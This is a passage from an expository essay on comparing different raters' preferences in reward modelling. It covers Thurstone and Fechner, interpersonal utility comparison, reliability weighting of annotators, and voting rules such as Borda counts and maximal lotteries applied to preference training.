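The third pair, A and C, provides a check on the distances Thurstone drew. With the distances and dispersions above, C should beat A 84.5% of the time. If all three dispersions were equal, two steps of 0.555 would add up to 1.11, and C should win 86.6% of the time. The difference is small enough that measuring it would take thousands of judgements. Even so, comparisons of overlapping pairs can show that two differences noticed equally often are unequal in size.

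No such check exists between two people. To find out whether one of Ines's JNDs equals one of Omar's, someone would have to compare her impressions with his, and no judge has both. Edgeworth treated the equality of JNDs within one mind and across minds as two versions of one unprovable axiom. On Thurstone's account, equality within one mind is an empirical claim, which is sometimes false, and only equality across minds can't be tested by comparisons.

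Critics had accused Fechner since the 1870s of confusion about JNDs and faulty derivations, and Luce and the psychologist Ward Edwards added mathematical objections in 1958. They granted that JNDs are equal and asked which scale follows. Fechner had treated the JND as infinitely small and used calculus to add up the steps, which works under Weber's law but not in general. Suppose that the JND grows with the square root of the stimulus, as the psychologist James McKeen Cattell had proposed for errors of observation. Calculus then gives a sensation scale of 2√R for a stimulus of size R. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 100 to 110 are each one JND, so they should have equal lengths on this scale, but their lengths are 0.83 and 0.98.

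Dzhafarov and Colonius defend Fechner, arguing that his critics misread him, largely because of how he explained himself. Even if they are right, his derivation still assumes that JNDs are equal steps in sensation, which other psychologists doubted. In the 1950s S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to how loud sounds seemed, and concluded that a JND between loud sounds is a bigger step in sensation than a JND between faint ones. His opponents could reply that the numbers people assign are no better a guide to sensation than their errors. The two sides could have this dispute because both methods measure the same listener.

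### Comparing coefficients between groups

Economists met the same problem when they used choice models to compare groups of people. Suppose three groups of travellers choose between trains that differ in price and journey time. An analyst fits a logit model to each group, setting the noise scale to 1 as usual.

| Group | Coefficient per minute saved | Coefficient per pound saved | Value of an hour | Choose a train 30 minutes faster and £4 dearer |
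|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.30 | £12 | 65% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | £12 | 55% |
| C | 0.06 | 0.10 | £36 | 80% |

Each coefficient is a taste multiplied by that group's own β, so the minutes column alone doesn't show how the groups compare in how much they care about time. Group A's coefficient for minutes is three times group B's, but all of B's coefficients are exactly a third of A's, so B may have the same tastes and simply choose more erratically. Groups A and C have the same coefficient for minutes, but they may not care equally about time. No single multiplier turns A's coefficients into C's, so those two groups must differ in more than scale.

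Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a widely used test for this in 1993. The analyst first fits each group separately, then fits both groups together with the same coefficients and one free multiplier for the second group. If the joint model fits almost as well, the groups differ at most in scale. The analyst then fixes the multiplier at 1. If the fit gets much worse, the analyst concludes that the scales differ. The analyst can ask which tastes differ between groups only after this, and the test still can't show whether the second group is noisier or cares less about both time and money.

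Economists often avoid the problem by reporting ratios. Dividing the coefficient for a minute by the coefficient for a pound cancels β and gives £12 an hour for groups A and B. This ratio shows how much money people in each group would give up for an hour, but not whether an hour matters equally to both groups, because a pound may matter more to one group than to the other.

The error could be large. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, one step of angle affected one participant's choices six times as much as another's, but this doesn't mean that the first person's bars were tilted six times as far. We can't measure preferences independently the way we can measure angles, so the same sixfold gap could easily be mistaken for a difference in how much people care.

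Averaging such people can also produce a result that resembles none of them. For this reason, Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, warns against averaging the data of people whose utility functions have different shapes. He was writing about curved utility for money, but pooling choice curves causes a similar problem, as the shrunken gap between Ines and Omar showed.

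### Agreement without a common unit

Even so, people compare one another's preferences. Someone might give up an evening out because staying in means more to their spouse. Couples also seem to get better at this, and increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, argue that two people could come to agree completely even if there were nothing real to estimate.

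*Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others* (Narens and Skyrms, 2018) uses the example of a couple deciding who washes the dishes. Suppose Adam minds the job by 2 units on his own scale, and Eve minds it by 3 on hers. Since neither unit is fixed, each person needs a factor for converting the other's units into their own. If Adam counts one of Eve's units as two of his, he compares 6 for her with 2 for himself. If Eve counts one of Adam's units as half of hers, she compares 1 for him with 3 for herself. They agree that Eve minds more, and because their factors are inverses of each other, they will agree about every other comparison too.

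With the factors swapped, Adam halves Eve's figure and compares 1.5 with his 2, while Eve doubles Adam's and compares 4 with her 3. They again agree about everything, but now Adam minds more. Both pairs of factors fit their individual choices equally well.

Narens and Luce prove this for any increasing conversion, provided the other person uses its inverse. They then let the couple answer more questions, such as whether one combination of outcomes would benefit them jointly more than another. If both work out joint benefit by adding, the conversion must be a straight line, but its slope, which is the exchange rate, remains free. Narens and Luce find an artificial formula, x + y + x²y², that would fix the rate, but they reject it because its joint rankings change when one rewrites both people's utilities in a way that leaves every comparison between them the same.

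Narens and Skyrms add a model of how a couple might settle on a rate. Suppose Adam starts by counting one of Eve's units as 1 of his, while Eve thinks it should count as 4. Each time they disagree, Adam moves an eighth of the remaining distance towards her figure, and Eve moves a quarter of it towards his. The disagreement shrinks by three eighths each time, and they converge on 2. If Adam yielded twice as fast as Eve instead, they would converge on 3. In this model, the rate they come to regard as a fact depends on how readily each of them yielded.

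Adding a third person provides a possible test. Suppose Adam and Eve agree that one of Eve's units is worth two of Adam's, and Adam and Susanne agree that one of Adam's is worth two of Susanne's. One of Eve's units should then be worth four of Susanne's, but Eve and Susanne may agree on three if they compare their units separately. Narens and Luce predicted that pairs who reach their agreements independently would usually be inconsistent in this way. Narens and Skyrms say that the data for such a test are hard to find.

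The data may not tell us much about whether a common unit exists. Three people who estimated one another's heights in separate pairs would also produce some inconsistent results, even though heights are real. Consistent results would not prove much either, because the three could talk until their rates matched. So Narens and Luce counter the popular argument for a common unit from everyday agreement, but they don't show that no common unit exists.

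Raters are in a weaker position than Adam and Eve because they never negotiate. The developer sets the exchange rate between their utilities by fixing every rater's β at 1, and no answer to a comparison could show that this rate is wrong.

### Evidence that fits several rates

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes three claims that economists often conflate. Comparisons of utility are underdetermined if different exchange rates fit all the evidence equally well. They are indeterminate if there is also no fact about which rate is right. They are impossible if nobody can make them in a way that isn't arbitrary. List accepts that the evidence leaves the rate open, but denies that this makes comparison impossible.

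His argument for the first claim supposes far more evidence than anyone has. The observer knows how each person ranks all options and gambles, and can also measure some outward sign of utility, such as brain activity, facial expression or how readily someone picks one option over another. Even then, one can multiply a person's utilities by 10 and assume that this person's utility shows up in outward signs at a tenth of the usual rate, and all the predictions stay the same. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the narrower point that choice behaviour alone can't determine whose preference is stronger.

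The gap closes under an extra condition, that everyone's utility turns into outward signs in the same way. For signs that respond to differences in utility, List writes this condition as one increasing function, shared by everyone, from the difference in utility between two options to the size of the sign. If the sign is a rater's probability of choosing x over y and the function is σ, every rater chooses x with probability σ(u(x) − u(y)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1 for everyone. The usual assumption in reward modelling is therefore a special case of the condition that List thinks no evidence can establish.

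List describes three attitudes to the assumption that people who behave alike feel alike. A realist believes it is true, perhaps because similar brains produce similar feelings. A pragmatist, like the economist John Harsanyi, thinks it is bad science to assume hidden differences between people who behave alike in every relevant way. A sceptic sees no reason to assume anything. List is closest to the pragmatist, and he compares the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. When another English speaker says "rabbit", the evidence is compatible with a bizarre meaning such as "undetached rabbit part". We take the word to mean rabbit because that is the simplest reading, and it would be odd to conclude that English speakers can't understand one another.

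The parallel is persuasive when people behave alike in all relevant respects, as the pragmatist's rule requires. But two raters with the same choice shares may differ in other relevant ways. Ines and Ruth give the same answers, so a developer who has only their answers has no reason to treat them differently. If Ruth also writes long complaints about bad responses and Ines shrugs at them, the simplest reading is no longer that they care equally.

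List's other way of fixing a rate is to stipulate, on openly ethical grounds, that moving from some agreed state of deprivation to some agreed state of plenty counts as the same gain for everyone. A developer could do something similar by making each rater's rewards for a fixed set of responses span the same range. Suppose Ines's rewards for the set span 8 units and Omar's span 2. If Ines prefers x to y by 4 units and Omar prefers y to x by 1, both gaps become half the common range and the two responses tie, whereas x wins on the usual convention.

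Luce later looked for a unit that would need no such stipulation. In his 2010 paper he repeats that on ordinary utility scales there is no principled way to choose equal units for different people. He then considers the utility of receiving two things together:

U(x and y) = U(x) + U(y) + δ × U(x) × U(y).

If δ is zero, utilities add and their unit is arbitrary, so they can't be compared between people. If δ is negative, a person's utility for gains has a ceiling at −1/δ. If δ is positive, the utility of losses has a floor. Luce proposes measuring utility as a fraction of the distance from zero to this limit, so there is no unit to choose. To find a person's type, one offers a choice between two gambles with the same average, such as an even chance of 160 or 50 and an even chance of 140 or 70. Someone who prefers the safer gamble has a negative δ, and someone who prefers the riskier one has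 a positive δ. Informal polls at his talks suggested that most academics had a negative δ.

This idea is ingenious, but it doesn't resolve Jevons's worry. Suppose one person feels everything ten times as strongly as another who makes the same choices. The first person's utilities are then ten times as large and their δ is a tenth as large, so the product, which is all that Luce's scale uses, is unchanged. The same cancellation occurs with β and u. Luce's scale treats everyone's ceiling as equally high, much as Ng treats everyone's JND as equally large.

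### Guessing instead of measuring

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks economists were wrong to start calling such comparisons meaningless. He blames logical positivism, a philosophical movement that considered a statement meaningful only if observation could verify it. He points out that a strict version of that standard would make it meaningless to ask whether another person has feelings or only imitates someone who does.

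His main example has five kindergarten children and two options. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so someone who knows only the rankings will choose x. Then a messenger reports that x gives the four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and that the fifth child will die of an illness under x and recover under y. No ranking has changed, but anybody would switch to y. In a second version, the messenger says only that the four children seemed barely interested in the question, while the fifth would be devastated by x. Pearce says this would make him doubt x as well, because a ranking is "just a shadow" of what the options are like for the people who live through them.

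Pearce treats the observer as a Bayesian, who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. She doesn't need to know the exchange rate to choose. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that all five children's stakes are equal, and 10% likely that the fifth child's stake is a hundred times each of the others'. The fifth child's expected loss from x is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, against a total gain of 4 for the rest. She chooses y, even though she thinks x is 90% likely to be better.

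Such an observer would treat a rater's consistency as one hint among others about how much the rater cares. This is more sensible than fixing β at 1 without thinking about it or refusing to compare people. But it assumes that there is a fact about the exchange rate to guess at. A follower of Narens and Luce can ask what her 10% is a probability of if no such fact exists. Pearce's examples have most force here because it is hard to believe that nothing makes the dying child's stake larger than a stake in a toy.

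His examples are less convincing for reward models. A death outweighs a toy at any plausible exchange rate, so one can be confident of the comparison without a precise unit. When Ines and Omar disagree about the tone of an email, the comparison may well depend on whether the rate is 2 or 5, and an observer's guess at the rate could be little better than the developer's default.

### What adding already assumes

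A developer may accept that the noise unit is only a convention and still average the rewards. The convention view is weakest here, because changing the unit can change which option has the higher total. Ines's gap of 4 in favour of x and Omar's gap of 1 in favour of y give x the higher total. Multiplying both Omar's rewards and his noise by 5 leaves his choice probabilities unchanged but gives y the higher total. So on this view "x is better overall" is meaningless, yet the trained model acts on it.

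The choice of unit can change which option wins, and some raters lose by it. It therefore matters which unit we use, whereas it hardly matters which side of the road people drive on as long as everyone follows the same rule. The unit needs a defense on other grounds, such as fairness or simplicity, which are the grounds Edgeworth and Ng gave for theirs.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that if nothing about one person's utility is comparable with anyone else's, no method of ranking three or more options for a group can meet four conditions. The method must work whatever the members' utilities are, put x above y if everyone does, rank x and y based only on what people think of x and y, and not let any one member dictate the result. List reviews eight assumptions about what can be compared, and finds that a method meeting all four conditions exists under exactly those that allow some comparison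 between people, whether of levels, units or a common zero point.

A developer could therefore drop one of Arrow's conditions, as voting methods do, or look for a comparison between people that is easier to defend than a comparison of their units. A common zero point is enough if the developer multiplies gains instead of adding them. Suppose Ines rates x 6 and y 2 above some baseline response, and Omar rates them 1 and 2 above it. The products are 6 for x and 4 for y. If all of Omar's figures are multiplied by 10, the products become 60 and 40, so x still wins. The sums change from 7 for x and 4 for y to 16 and 22, so y wins instead. Multiplying removes the need for an exchange rate, but comparisons don't fix a zero point either, so the developer has to choose the baseline. If the developer chooses another baseline that Omar likes just as much but Ines rates 8 units lower, the products are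 14 for x and 20 for y, and y wins.

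## Noise as error: giving reliable raters more weight

If Ines and Omar are trying to judge the same thing, we don't have to compare their utilities. When two people guess the weight of a parcel, the parcel has one weight, so it makes sense to trust the better guesser more. Much of machine learning treats raters this way. In the usual model, which Freedman (2026) sets out in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, every response has a true reward, and a rater is more likely to choose wrongly when two rewards are close. The formula is the logit model with the rater's own utility u(x) replaced by r(x), a reward that is the same for everybody.

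Researchers in this tradition call such a rater Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, and call β the rater's rationality. Others call it competency, ability or reliability. These terms imply that a rater with a low β fails to see which response is better, not that the rater cares little or wants something else.

Assuming a shared reward also fixes the ratio between raters' βs, which comparisons alone can't do. If Ines's log odds are four times Omar's on every pair, her β must be four times his, because both face the same gaps in reward. Only the overall scale remains free. The model can't represent Ruth, who is as noisy as Omar but cares four times as much, and would count her as an expert.

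### Why a consistent rater is better evidence

Suppose the developer knows each rater's β. Let g be the true gap between x and y, so that a rater picks x with probability p = σ(βg). Let a be 1 if the rater picks x and 0 if the rater picks y. The log-likelihood of the answer is

a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to g is

β(a − p).

The bracket is a correction, the difference between the rater's answer and the probability that the current estimate predicts. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the g at which these corrections, each multiplied by its rater's β, sum to zero.

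For example, suppose Ines (β = 4) picks x, Omar (β = 1) picks y, and there are no other answers. Without weights, the estimated gap is zero. With weights, the estimated gap g satisfies 4 × (1 − σ(4g)) = σ(g), which gives 0.43 in favour of x.

The average of the squared slope is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer narrows down g. Since (a − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information is

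β²p(1 − p).

With many answers, the variance of the estimate is about one divided by the total information. For very close pairs, p is near one half, so the information in each answer grows with the square of β, and one answer from Ines gives almost as much information as sixteen from Omar. As the gap widens, her advantage shrinks, and eventually Omar's answers give more information than hers.

| True gap | Information in one answer from Ines | Information in one answer from Omar | Ines's answer in units of Omar's |
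|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.84 | 0.25 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 2, Ines picks x 99.97% of the time, and she would pick it about as often at a gap of 3, so her answers barely help distinguish the two gaps. Thurstone gave one-sided answers little weight for much the same reason. For estimating a gap of 1, the most informative rater has a β of about 2.4, well below Ines's.

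However, a more consistent rater's choice is always stronger evidence of which response is better. Suppose x is equally likely to be better by 1 or worse by 1. The odds that x is better rise to 2.7 to 1 if Omar picks it, and to 55 to 1 if Ines does. Four raters like Omar would all have to pick x to give the same odds as Ines alone.

It therefore matters who judges a given pair. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assume each rater's β is known in advance and look for the most informative rater to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also let raters differ in expertise and cost. By the formula above, a developer who wants to know the sizes of gaps should ask Ines about close pairs and Omar about lopsided ones.

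Modelling β also fixes the misfit that pooled training produced when Ines and Omar had identical utilities for three responses. If the model includes each rater's β, rewards of 2 for x, 1 for y and 0 for z fit all their choice probabilities exactly.

The weights here serve a different purpose from those in Ng's sum. When raters share a reward, β affects how quickly the estimate approaches the true gap but not where it ends up. With enough data, Omar's answers alone would lead to the same rewards as Ines's. Ines's answers get more weight because they are more precise, like readings from a better thermometer, and not because her interests matter more. This is the strongest argument for weighting by consistency, since it requires no view about whose gains are larger.

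### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In practice developers don't know β. Crowdsourcing platforms often test workers on questions with agreed answers, called a gold standard, but such questions cost money and often don't exist. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards and each worker's β together. Their algorithm alternates between updating every β with the rewards fixed and updating the rewards with every β fixed. Because the scale is otherwise free, they fix the overall spread of the rewards.

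In each round, the estimate for a worker is

β = Σd_i / (2 × Σκ_i d_i²).

Here d_i is the current reward of the response that the worker picked in comparison i, minus the reward of the one they rejected, and κ_i is a positive number calculated from the current estimates. The numerator therefore determines the sign of β, which is positive if the worker mostly picks responses with high rewards. Those rewards come from everybody's answers, so the formula measures agreement with the other workers. It doesn't compare a worker's answers with their own earlier ones.

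When the algorithm updates the rewards, a choice by a worker with β of 0.5 counts half as much as a choice by a worker with β of 1. If β is negative, the algorithm counts each choice as evidence for the response the worker rejected. Shejole and colleagues limit β to between −1 and 1, and describe a worker at 1 as ideal, at 0 as a random spammer and at −1 as adversarial. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, the algorithm outperformed other methods and still performed well when many workers were spammers. This helps on platforms where some people click at random to earn more per hour.

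A clearly negative estimate of β means that a rater consistently disagrees with the ranking, since arbitrary answers would give an estimate near zero. *am-ELO* (2025), a method for ranking chatbots from public votes, can therefore mislead when it calls an annotator with negative ability (its term for β) anomalous and suggests that such a person may be answering inconsistently or arbitrarily.

Researchers now apply similar models to language models that act as judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each judge has its own parameter for how well it tells responses apart. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does much the same and reports better rankings than unweighted methods, but it assumes that judges' errors are independent. If several judges favor long answers, the method will treat their agreement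 as evidence of skill. The paper leaves shared biases to future work.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about emotion, estimates a reliability coefficient for every annotator and, unusually, describes it as a model estimate rather than an independent measure of accuracy. The same description applies to all the coefficients above.

### Reliability by kind of person, pair and answer

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply one shared reward by a scale that depends on the rater's background, instead of giving each rater a separate β. They fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons built from the ratings in PRISM, using details such as the rater's age, education, religion, location and familiarity with language models. They call the scale rationality and interpret a value of zero or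 less as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

Rationality was 0.28 higher than in a baseline group for people aged 55 to 64, 0.16 higher for people in the United States and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people who were unsure whether they had used one directly. The narrow confidence intervals exclude zero, so the differences are probably not due to chance in sampling, if the model is right. But rationality was also 0.13 higher for people who had never married, and it is hard to see why they would be better judges of chatbot answers. A more plausible explanation is that the fitted reward is closer to their tastes. A person from a country with few raters in the data could likewise get a low score because the fitted reward is further from their tastes. In their survey of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun, two of whom worked on both papers, call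 variation between users in PRISM "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance".

Liu, Lu and Sun also show that choosing responses by a cautious lower estimate of the reward usually gives better results than choosing by the plain estimate. Both methods use the same rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether modelling rationality improved the rewards.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use datasets in which several people judged the same pair. They assume that each pair has a latent true preference, which may be a tie, though they call it a statistical summary and not an objectively correct answer. For each annotator, they estimate the chance of each possible answer given each true preference, and define reliability as the average chance of answering correctly. They then give each pair a training weight that depends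 on how much its reliable annotators agree, and drop the pairs whose estimated preference is a tie.

The weighting is fairly mild. The formula gives a pair a weight of 0.51 when five equally reliable annotators split three to two, and 0.88 when they are unanimous. Dropping ties probably matters more. Ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29% on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2.

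Huang and colleagues added their method to three ways of training a language model on preferences, with two base models and two datasets. The trained models' win rates against older versions of GPT-4 rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. On a benchmark of difficult requests, one small Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

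These gains don't show that the method found the more reliable people. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave which answer, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position in the list of annotations as one annotator. They argue that the positions differ systematically, and the method also helped on this dataset. But part of the gain may come from removing contested pairs, and a win rate against GPT-4 can't show whether people disagreed on those pairs because they were confusing or because people wanted different things.

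Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weight individual answers without knowing who gave them. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each answer gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the probability of the recorded answer is

w × p₊ + (1 − w) × p₋,

where p₊ is the probability that the true preference matches the answer and p₋ the probability that it is the opposite. A weight of 1 means ordinary training, a weight of one half means that the answer has no effect, and a weight of 0 reverses it. The algorithm leaves the weight at 1 when the model agrees with an answer or contradicts it only mildly. Stronger contradictions lower the weight, and the strongest can lower it to 0.

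Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well such methods can detect reversed answers. Suppose someone knows the true gap g between two responses and must decide whether one recorded answer was reversed. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, even the best rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|g|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 12% at a gap of 2. So for close pairs nobody can reliably tell a reversed answer from ordinary noise.

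In their test on a language model, Luo and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% to 30% of the labels. Their method's win rate did not fall as more labels were reversed, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on the unaltered labels. This is good evidence that the method copes with mistakes. But the reversed labels were errors by construction, so the experiment doesn't show how the method treats raters who sincerely disagree.

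### Comparing raters with themselves

Another approach is to check whether a rater gives the same answer twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose repeating questions at different times, in different words and in a different order. They would exclude or down-weight a rater's answers that shift on content that gives no basis for a preference. If the answers depend on which consideration the wording brings to mind, they recommend improving the question and interpreting the answers with caution.

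Annotators often gave inconsistent ratings. In PRISM, annotators sometimes rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, and in 20% of 683 such cases the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, one annotator gave two requests for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm ratings of 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in technical phrasing.

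These checks don't penalise raters for disagreeing with each other, which is a great advantage over estimating β from a shared reward. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the checks can't detect when raters interpret a criterion differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while measuring something different from a rater who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

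The two approaches can also give different results for the same population. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun found clear differences in rationality between demographic groups. The studies used different data and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but we would expect it if Liu, Lu and Sun's measure partly captures agreement with the majority.

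Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether weighting or filtering by these checks would improve a reward model.

### Nine raters and a dissenter

Suppose ten raters compare formal answers with informal ones. Nine prefer the formal answer and each pick it 88% of the time. The tenth, Lena, is just as consistent but prefers the informal answer, picking it 88% of the time. Let x be a formal answer and y an informal one, and set the scale so that each of the nine has a β of 1 and a gap of 2 in favour of x.

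| Method | Lena's β | Gap in favour of x |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | fixed at 1 | 1.42 |
| Average of ten separate models | fixed at 1 | 1.60 |
| Shared reward, β at least 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Shared reward, β of either sign | −1 | 2.00 |

The first two methods let Lena's answers pull the gap towards y, although not by much. If β can't be negative, the best fit gives her a β of 0, the value for someone who clicks at random, and her answers have no effect. If β can be negative, she gets −1, the adversarial value, and the algorithm counts each informal answer she picks as evidence for the formal one. Because the information formula squares β, she provides as much evidence for the formal answer as any of the nine, so taking part works against her own preference.

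More data doesn't correct this. If raters share a reward, extra answers bring the estimate closer to the truth whatever the raters' weights. Here, the algorithm treats every further answer from Lena as more evidence that her β is −1.

The data also don't show who is mistaken. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the choice probabilities the same, but makes Lena the ideal annotator and the other nine adversaries. Luo and colleagues note the same symmetry in their method and resolve it by starting from an ordinary fit that trusts the labels. Choosing the version in which most raters are competent is reasonable, but then who counts as an adversary depends on how many raters share each taste. If nine more people with Lena's taste joined, the same rule would make her an ideal annotator and the original nine adversaries, although nobody had changed an answer.

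A rater who dissents only sometimes also loses influence. Suppose Marek agrees with the majority on three quarters of the pairs and wants the opposite on the rest, again choosing his preferred response 88% of the time, and every gap is 2. He sides with the majority in 69% of his answers, so his estimated β is 0.40. If he dissents on half the pairs, his estimated β is 0, which discards all his answers, even those on pairs where he agrees with the majority.

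Liu, Shi and Sun report that some researchers let β vary with the kind of question. This would restore his weight on the pairs where he agrees, but make him look even more hostile on the pairs where he disagrees.

A similar problem affects methods that don't use rater identities. If each of the original ten raters answers 100 times, about 195 answers favour the informal response, of which about 107 are slips by the other nine raters and 88 come from Lena. An algorithm that corrects the answers its model contradicts can't distinguish the two groups, so it would remove her preference along with their mistakes.

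### Questions with an answer

The shared-reward view is right when raters are judging a matter of fact. If nine raters know that Cyril Ramaphosa is the president of South Africa and one keeps picking the answer "Jacob Zuma", that rater's low β is deserved. The same holds for whether a piece of code runs, a sum is correct or a summary leaves out the main point. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons with clear differences in quality are of this sort. Most raters who disagree about tone will still prefer a readable answer to a garbled one.

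A majority can also be wrong about a fact. On a difficult medical question, nine laypeople may share a misconception that the tenth rater, a doctor, does not have. Estimating β from agreement would then give the doctor the lowest weight. Gold-standard questions solve this because the developer can find the right answers by other means and check each rater's answers against them.

This suggests that reliability weighting is appropriate when somebody could write an answer key without asking the raters what they like, because a rater who departs from that key is making an error. Other questions are matters of preference, such as how formal an email should be, how blunt advice should be, or whether a joke about religion is acceptable. A key for these would contain only somebody's preference, so calling Lena unreliable amounts to deciding that hers shouldn't count.

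Many comparisons mix rater error with differences in preference. An answer about a tax rule can be more accurate but colder than its rival, and a single β can't distinguish a rater who missed the rival's error from one who noticed it but valued warmth more. Developers can reduce the overlap by asking about accuracy and tone separately. Weighting raters by reliability then makes sense for accuracy, while tone needs a way to combine differing preferences. Freedman proposes fitting a small reward model to each person and combining the models' outputs by vote.

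## Counting comparisons as votes instead of measurements

Counting votes doesn't require a unit of utility. If 13 of 20 raters prefer response x to response y, x wins, and nobody has to decide how strong one rater's preference is compared with another's. A developer could therefore use comparisons only to see which response beats which, and combine the results with a rule from voting theory. With two responses, the rule is to take the majority winner, but with three or more, reasonable rules can pick different winners.

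Suppose 20 raters each rank three responses and always choose according to their ranking. Nine rank them x, y, z; seven rank them y, z, x; and four rank them z, x, y.

| Contest | Votes | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 13 to 7 for x | 65% |
| y against z | 16 to 4 for y | 80% |
| z against x | 11 to 9 for z | 55% |

The majority preferences form a cycle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle, although each rater's own ranking is consistent. Dong and colleagues use a similar cycle to show that no reward model can fit such results. The differences in reward from x to y, y to z and z back to x must add up to zero, but the log odds in the table (0.62, 1.39 and 0.20) add up to 2.21.

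The Copeland rule counts how many contests each response wins. Here each of the three responses wins one, so they tie. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers implicitly use this rule when they replace individual answers with majority labels before fitting a reward model.

The Borda rule ranks responses by their average share of the votes against the others. Response x gets 65% of the votes against y and 45% against z, so its Borda score is 55%. Response y scores 57.5% and z scores 37.5%, so y ranks first.

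A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over responses, chosen so that a response drawn at random from it is at least as popular, on average, as any rival. In the example it gives x a probability of 60%, y 10% and z 30%. This lottery ties with y, because x beats y by 30 points, z loses to y by 60, and 0.6 × 30 equals 0.3 × 60. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors similarly mixes the three moves so that no opponent has an edge. If one response beats all the others, the lottery puts all the probability on it.

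The Borda winner, y, is the least likely response in the lottery. Its high Borda score comes mostly from beating z by a wide margin. The lottery includes y only to offset x's losses to z, which are small.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, applies the idea of a maximal lottery to a whole language model. It aims for a model whose responses raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model, without assigning rewards to individual responses. In practice, developers approach this goal by training the model against versions of itself, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

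These rules don't remove choice noise, because the votes still come from noisy choices. When Omar compares x with y many times, 27% of his votes go to the response he likes less, while hardly any of Ines's votes go to the one she likes less. With only two responses, the Borda rule and the maximal lottery pick the same winner as pooled training, so Ines still narrowly outweighs two raters like Omar.

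### Standard training as a Borda count

Pooled Bradley–Terry training is close to a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution and the model can give each response any score. The proof starts from the matching condition described earlier, that the best fit predicts each response's Borda score correctly. This condition goes back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

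Now imagine entering a new response with score t against all the existing ones. The model predicts that its average win rate will be

f(t) = average over all responses z of σ(t − r(z)).

Each term rises with t, so f rises too. An existing response's Borda score is f at its reward (counting a comparison with itself as a tie), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

In the example with 20 raters, if the developer samples all pairs equally often, the fitted model puts y 0.07 above x and x 0.48 above z. It predicts that x would win 48% of the votes against y, although x won 65%. If the developer then trains the language model hard towards high reward, it will mostly produce y.

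Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and report the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. The same applies to standard training. Borda also breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of x and y should depend only on what people think of x and y. Without z, x would win with 65% of the votes. If the developer instead adds an exact copy of z, the Borda score of y rises to 65%, because y now has two easy opponents, and that of x falls to 51.7%.

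Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this can easily happen by accident. Exact copies share z's 30% and leave the rest of a maximal lottery unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are. A modified Bradley–Terry loss handles near-copies by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It needs a measure of how similar two responses are, so the developer has to choose a unit of distance between texts.

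### When the reward model can't match the vote

The proof lets each response's score vary independently. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, which limits the rankings it can produce. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example with three responses whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. The reward is that value times a weight. A positive weight ranks the responses in one order and a negative weight reverses it, so the model cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings.

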